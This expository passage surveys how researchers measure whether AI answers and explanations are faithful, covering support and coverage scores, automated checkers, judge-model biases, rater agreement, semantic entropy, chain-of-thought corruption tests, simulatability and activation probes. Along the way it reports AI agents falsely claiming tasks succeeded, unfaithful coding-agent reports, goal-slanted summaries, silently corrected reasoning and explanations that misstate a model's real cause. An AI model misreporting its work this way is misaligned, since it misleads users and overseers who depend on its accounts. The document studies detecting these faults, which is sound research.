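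Coverage is hard to measure on open-ended topics because nobody can list everything a good answer should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 data, which gives a complete record of the relevant pit stops, tyre changes and results. Six models explained racing decisions in three languages. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest support score (89%) but covered only 46% of the relevant facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a support score of 82% and covered 84% of the facts. When five models were told to include every fact they could support, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

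Both scores count trivial and vital facts equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested scoring methods on answers in which a model had falsified the most important fact. Its open-ended answers averaged 29 claims, so one such change would lower an unweighted support score by only about 3 percentage points. Unweighted scores would also undervalue testimony like that of John Dean, who got a meeting's dialogue wrong but was right about the cover-up.

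*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) weights each fact by its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. If the four facts missing from the engineer's report each count three times as much as the four she included, her coverage falls from 50% to 4/16, or 25%. But the engineer and her managers might disagree about which weights to use.

### Automated checkers

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. To check a claim, a reviewer gives the model the source passage and the claim, and accepts the claim if the probability is above a threshold, often 50%. "She restarted the server at 14:20" entails "The server restarted that afternoon" but not "The server had a memory leak".

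FActScore applied claim-by-claim checking to long answers. Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and had human raters check each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 71% in those from Perplexity, which could search the web. An automated version estimated these scores with an error of less than 2%. The score measures only whether claims are supported and leaves out refusals, so a model can raise it by writing less or declining difficult requests.

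Language models now usually split the text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted and found that one misrepresented the original text and that the model had missed three others. But when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran the same answers twice through VeriScore, a later system that checks claims against web searches, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two accurate lists can still give different scores because they divide the text differently.

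Amatya and colleagues also had two people label 300 claims. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Among the claims the two people agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A low score from such a checker may therefore partly reflect support that it failed to find or recognise.

Another approach is to give a general-purpose language model the source and the claim and ask for a verdict. Researchers call a model used this way a judge model. They also use decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared both kinds with their company's checker, which combines three models. The table gives results for 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a standard collection of claims that people have labelled. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns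 before it.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| General-purpose judge model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |

The best published checkers score about 79.5% on the full test, but checkers with similar scores can make very different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and a decision model costing 187 times less both scored about 74% on a smaller sample, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and the decision model accepted 23%. That difference should matter more than the similar overall scores to someone who wants to stop false statements from reaching customers.

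Breaking a text into parts before checking it can catch more unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones. GauntletScore, which works this way, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in summaries of long news articles, while one of its component models caught 21 when it judged each summary whole. But on a set based on Wikipedia citations, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the same component. Many of GauntletScore's errors on that set came from rejecting fair paraphrases or faulting claims over trivial details.

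Numbers in a structured record are easier to check than numbers in ordinary prose. *SoK* (2026) reports that a system that tests financial claims by formal calculation against company filings accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers in prose caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

Some apparent mistakes by checkers are errors in the answer key. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 test items from 14 collections, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. The researchers judged 6.7% of the items to be mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. In one ambiguous item, the answer depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. After they corrected or removed these items, MiniCheck, a specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth.

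How bad a system looks can also depend on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck marked 28.8% as unsupported and a judge model marked 11.0%. These figures include the 8.7% of claims that both marked.

### What sways a judge model

Judge models can mistake a confident report for evidence that a task was done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that sometimes reported success when the database showed otherwise. One told a customer that a $686 refund had gone through, but the database had no record of it. Advani gave transcripts like this to five judge models, using several prompts. None achieved an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Assertive wording added 0.27 to 0.36 to their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how likely the agent was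 to have finished the task, whether or not it had.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It had the advantage of training on transcripts labelled with the true outcome, so it could learn which confident phrases tended to accompany failures. For the same reason, it might work less well in another setting.

LLM judges can also penalise honest expressions of uncertainty. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a small Llama 3 model recognised 95% of one set of correct answers, but only 48% when they included phrases such as "I'm not sure". A larger Llama 3 model dropped only from 95% to 92%, and human judges showed no such bias. A model trained on a biased judge's scores would be rewarded for hiding its uncertainty.

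Newer judges still have biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests that changed features such as an answer's tone or position. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o.

A judge can check the evidence and still give a verdict that contradicts it. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected a database and both confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. One of them had also received a false warning attributed to an expert, and it still gave the agent a failing verdict.

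Adding more judges may not help much because judges tend to make the same mistakes, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found with majority votes. GauntletScore, which combines models from three companies, beat two of them by about 2 percentage points but had no clear advantage over the third.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers usually test automated checkers against human labels, but people disagree about labels too. Raw agreement can make them look more consistent than they are, since two raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

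kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, whether people or programs. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two entailment models checked 9,226 claims and agreed on 74.9%. One accepted 51.2% of the claims and the other 52.1%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept about 27% of the claims (0.512 × 0.521) and both would reject about 23% (0.488 × 0.479), so they would agree on about 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.749 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.50.

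Chance agreement is much higher when faults are rare. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of claims will agree on 90.5% of all claims (0.95² + 0.05²) but have a kappa of zero. Almost all of their agreement is on claims that neither rater flagged.

The two raters in Amatya and colleagues' audit agreed on 78% of claims, with a kappa of 0.50. The kappa between their consensus and the program VeriScore was higher, at 0.65. Using more raters produces more reliable labels. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar had three students label 608 answers. Reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for a single student and 0.82 for the average of all three.

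### How many alarms are right

How far to trust an alarm also depends on how rare faults are. Suppose a checker flags 90% of faulty reports (90% sensitivity) and passes 90% of sound ones (90% specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 reports.

| Faulty reports | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 (37%) | 333 | 63 | 84% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% |

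The checker is equally good in both rows. When only 5% of reports are faulty, it raises more false alarms than correct ones, because it wrongly flags a tenth of the many sound reports. The 37% is the share of coding agents' reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim. Another study found severe misrepresentations in about 2% of sessions. If a company cared only about those, only 16% of the alarms would be right.

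Passing the check is more informative when faults are rare. In the second row, the checker passes 860 reports, and only five of them are faulty. Its alarms would be useful for choosing which reports a person reads, since the 140 reports it flags include 45 of the 50 faulty ones.

The share of reports that a checker flags is also a poor estimate of how many are faulty. In the second row it flags 14%, nearly three times the true rate. If its error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them:

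true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 5%

Real tests show the same effect. Fewer than 8% of the 16,371 claims in RAGTruth, the largest part of LLM-AggreFact, are unsupported. GauntletScore flagged 91% of the unsupported claims and accepted 85% of the supported ones. It therefore flagged about 1,150 claims correctly and about 2,280 wrongly, so only about a third of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

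### Faults in the record and misleading selection

A claim can fail the check because the record is incomplete. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims in Google's AI summaries with the pages they cited and found 11% inconsistent with them. The researchers hadn't downloaded some cited pages that contained user-written content. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%.

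The choice of record can matter as much as the choice of checker. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subjects' Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, support scores for long answers fell by about 20 percentage points. The biographies hadn't changed, so many of the newly unsupported claims may well have been true. When a claim can't be settled from the record, researchers can leave it unlabelled, as Yang and colleagues did with 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected.

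Records can also be wrong or inconsistent. Wikipedia's text credited Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for directing the film *Kick*, but a table on the site listed only one. Min and colleagues concluded that the table was right. An account that repeats the text is therefore false, even though part of the record supports it.

Even a fully supported account can mislead. If the engineer deleted her four faulty claims, her support score would rise to 100%. But her managers still wouldn't know about the update a colleague installed seven minutes before the errors began, and might assume that the server had failed by itself. The coverage score would reveal this gap if the reviewer had listed the update as important. The COMPare audit of clinical trials had such a list in the trials' registered outcomes, but most accounts don't come with one.

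Some slanted accounts do well on both scores. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 models sets of three favourable and three unfavourable facts and asked for a summary to help somebody make a decision. They then repeated the request with an institutional goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal barely changed which facts the models included. The largest shift in balance was about one fact in every ten summaries. But all the models moved favourable facts nearer the start and worded the facts to suit the goal. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small.

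A reviewer can also ask what someone who read only the account would believe. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) applied this test to news stories that groups of models had discussed. A model judged whether the facts that survived the discussion would give readers a significantly wrong understanding of the event. Losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could mislead readers even when many other facts survived. This test can catch misleading selections of facts that claim-by-claim scoring misses, but it depends on the judge model's estimate of what readers would conclude.

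## Testing an explanation when the cause is hidden

A reviewer can check what the server engineer did against her log, but no log records why a language model gave an answer or why a shopper chose a pair of stockings. Researchers can still test an explanation by working out what else should happen if it is true. Suppose a bank's model turns down an applicant, and the explanation is that her income was too low. The model should accept an otherwise identical applicant with a much higher income. If it turns down that applicant too, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Accepting her would show that income matters, though something else may have mattered too.

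### Asking the same question again

One check is to ask a model the same question several times. If its answers disagree, it probably isn't retrieving a fact it knows. But "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer, so counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues measured disagreement in meaning instead.

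They sampled ten answers to each question and had another model group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Groups of 5, 3 and 2 answers give −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0, and if they all differ, it is 2.30. This version counts every answer equally, so it works even when a developer hides the model's probabilities. A version that weights answers by their probabilities performed about equally well.

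When the researchers asked Llama 2 70B what the protein STARD10 does, its answers ranged from cell movement to fat metabolism, so their semantic entropy was high. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer, scored 0.69. The grouping sometimes fails. Llama correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998, but some of its answers gave only the year, so the method treated them as a disagreement.

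The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar acknowledged this to the University of Oxford (2024). *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave the same answer all ten times for about 12% of its errors on one set of questions. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the answers a model gives consistently are wrong in some data sets.

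Rewording the question exposes some of these errors. Semantic entropy is worst at detecting the errors that persist through every rewording, which Kim and colleagues call confabulations.

Consistency is even weaker evidence when the answer is an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku might give the same explanation, that it carried the 1, every time someone asked how it added two numbers, because people usually explain addition that way. Nisbett and Wilson's readers and observers also agreed closely about what affected the readers' ratings, and they were mostly wrong.

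### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can change the text and see whether the answer changes. For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off at different points, sometimes before the first sentence, and asked for an answer based on what remained. Their score is roughly

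reliance = average share of answers that change, over all the cuts

The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

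The table shows the results for four of the eight sets.

| Questions | Reliance, from cuts | Reliance, from planted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in many subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

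On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer no matter how much of its reasoning was left. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so gains in accuracy don't reliably show whether a model uses its reasoning. A model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than the larger model did on seven of the eight sets, probably because it could answer fewer of the questions without it.

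If a model rarely follows mistakes planted in its reasoning, that doesn't prove the original reasoning was a rationalisation, because a capable model may rightly ignore a mistake. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in Gemma 2 9B's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exams in many subjects and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error. Changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

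It is hard to tell whether a model noticed an error or passed over it. When Jia and Mu changed the instructions to the judge model that classified these cases, the share it labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models were just starting again from the question. With the question removed, some models, especially the larger ones, still reached the right answer from corrupted reasoning.

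If a model corrects an error without saying so, its account of its reasoning can be unfaithful even when the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when the correct length is 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

The layout of the text can also distort these tests. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models finished solutions to mathematics problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B by 76 percentage points. When the answer line was removed first, the same corruption reduced accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the answer line, so the test showed where the answer was written rather than which steps mattered.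 When correct working ended in a wrong answer, a 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1% of the time.

Garcia recommends first checking whether the model can answer without the reasoning, then noting where the answer appears in the text and corrupting each part in turn. Lanham's planted-mistake test is less affected by answers already stated in the text because the model writes the rest of the reasoning itself, including any answer line.

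Even a well-controlled test shows only that the written reasoning affects the answer. Reasoning that argues for a professor's choice without mentioning the professor could still pass the test.

### Why tests that provoke errors stop working

Hint tests and paired opposite questions depend on the model making a mistake. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that better models make fewer of these mistakes, so these tests have less to measure.

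Suppose researchers add misleading hints to 1,000 questions. An older model follows 300 of the hints and discloses their influence 75 times, a rate of 25%. A newer model follows four and discloses their influence once, which is also 25%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The newer model is better at resisting hints, but four cases are too few to show how honestly it explains itself when something does influence it.

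The opposite-question test has nearly reached this point. The lowest rate that Arcuschin and colleagues reported amounts to only about two unfaithful pairs. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Using an explanation to predict other answers

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that works even when the model makes no mistakes. It checks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. Even a good model should sometimes change its diagnosis when a patient's age or symptoms are changed.

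In their test, a model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees this decision and the details of a similar patient. It predicts what the first model will decide about the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

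If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, a net reduction of 30% in its errors. A score of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make the predictor less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. They used five models as predictors, including at least three of the 18. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

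Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a model with no access to how the first model reached its answer. To test this, the researchers substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an informed outsider, and here the outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit of the models' own.

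Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same dilemma. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have affected the choices, but the stated principle can't explain both.

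An explanation can improve predictions without being true. If a bank's model rejects applicants because of their postcode, and people in those areas tend to have low incomes, an explanation that attributes the rejections to income will help predict the model's decisions. It would give the wrong prediction for a well-paid applicant from a rejected area, but researchers would only see the error if they tested such a case.

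A predictor can also do well without using the explanation. In Poché, Jourdan and colleagues' *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), predictor models that saw only the task and the possible labels matched more than 70% of another model's answers on several data sets. Half of the other model's answers were wrong, so a predictor that solved every case correctly would have matched only 50%. The predictors must therefore have shared many of its mistakes. The normalised gain corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy without an explanation. But a useful explanation will still appear useless if the predictor ignores it.

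Replacing meaningful labels such as "surgeon" with "Class_0" stops a predictor from relying on what it knows about surgeons. But Poché and colleagues found that, with the labels replaced, the highest-scoring "explanations" only revealed which label meant "surgeon" and gave no information about how the model decided.

Human readers may benefit less from explanations than predictor models do. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalised gain of about 5% that could be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

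Explanations most helped people predict GPT-4's answer to a new question when they stated a rule that applied to it. Others contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer, and led some people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant expected GPT-4 to judge police work dangerous because an explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The study was small and used an old model, but it shows that when people feel better informed about a model, that feeling is poor evidence that they can predict its answers.

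### What activations can add

Researchers who can run a model themselves can also look for the cause of an answer in its activations. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but later layers may not use it. A probe that is flexible enough can find patterns in noise, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove or change it and see whether later computation changes as expected, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends. Removing almost anything may disturb a model a little, so they need a comparison:

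effect = share of answers that change − share that change after an equally large random removal

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B after telling it to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They split its activations into 16,384 features and ranked these by how heavily a truth probe weighted them, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

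Over five runs, removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed an average of 10.5% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, compared with 1.0% for random removals. The probe-only features therefore had some influence on the answers, but relying on the probe alone would have exaggerated their importance. Removing larger sets of shared features changed up to 27% of answers.

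Information can also affect an answer without being easy for a probe to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in pictures. Changing some middle-layer activations changed the count the models gave, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. In the final layer, by contrast, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

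To show that an explanation is grounded, researchers also have to connect the cause of the behaviour to the explanation. One way is to insert a concept into a model's activations and check whether its report changes. Atkinson and colleagues instead compared the parts of a model that produced its choices with the parts that produced its reports about them. In models with accurate reports, layer 38 contributed most to both. In models with inaccurate reports, layer 38 contributed most to the reports, but layer 49 contributed most to the choices. This comparison doesn't require anybody to judge whether the report sounds right, so it would be useful if the report's subject were too complicated to check.

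These methods can still miss a cause. If a model reaches an answer by two routes and either is enough, removing one may not change the answer. Outsiders also can't use these methods on most commercial models, because they can't see the activations.

### Predicting a decision and explaining it

Researchers also use language models to explain human decisions, whose causes are also hidden. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that these researchers often treat three achievements as one.

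| Achievement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Predicting a decision | The model is right about choices it hasn't seen |
| Giving a plausible rationale | Readers find its reasons coherent and informative |
| Explaining the decision | Its reasons identify a specific cause, and the evidence rules out accounts that merely sound right |

Suppose a model predicts which gambles people will accept and generates the explanation that they turn some down because they hate losing money. The prediction may be accurate and the reason plausible, but a program given only the choices could add the same reason afterwards. People might also turn down the gambles because they dislike uncertainty, whether or not they could lose anything.

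A researcher could separate these causes by changing how the choice is presented. In one version, people receive £100 and may then bet it on a coin toss, winning £110 or losing the £100. In the other, they choose between a certain £100 and a coin toss that pays £210 or nothing. The possible final sums are the same, so people who care only about those sums, and dislike uncertainty about them, should choose the same way both times. People who particularly hate losses should be more willing to toss the coin in the second version, which doesn't describe any outcome as a loss. If the model's reason is right, it should predict that difference.

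Wang's standard is also useful for judging people's explanations of their own choices. In the choice-blindness experiments, people's reasons for choices they hadn't made sounded as good as their reasons for real ones, so plausibility isn't enough. The stocking experiment meets the standard for explaining the group's choices, but not any one shopper's.

Morris and colleagues' participants were better at explaining how they had weighed the features of homes than observers who had seen their choices. This is evidence that the participants were not only applying common sense. However, they often wrongly described how they had combined the features.

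Some researchers object that it is unfair to hold language models to a stricter standard than people, whose reports are also unreliable. Wang replies that psychologists don't take people's reports at face value either. When a model explains somebody else's decision, its reasoning may faithfully show how it predicted that the person would refuse a gamble, but the person may have refused for a different reason.
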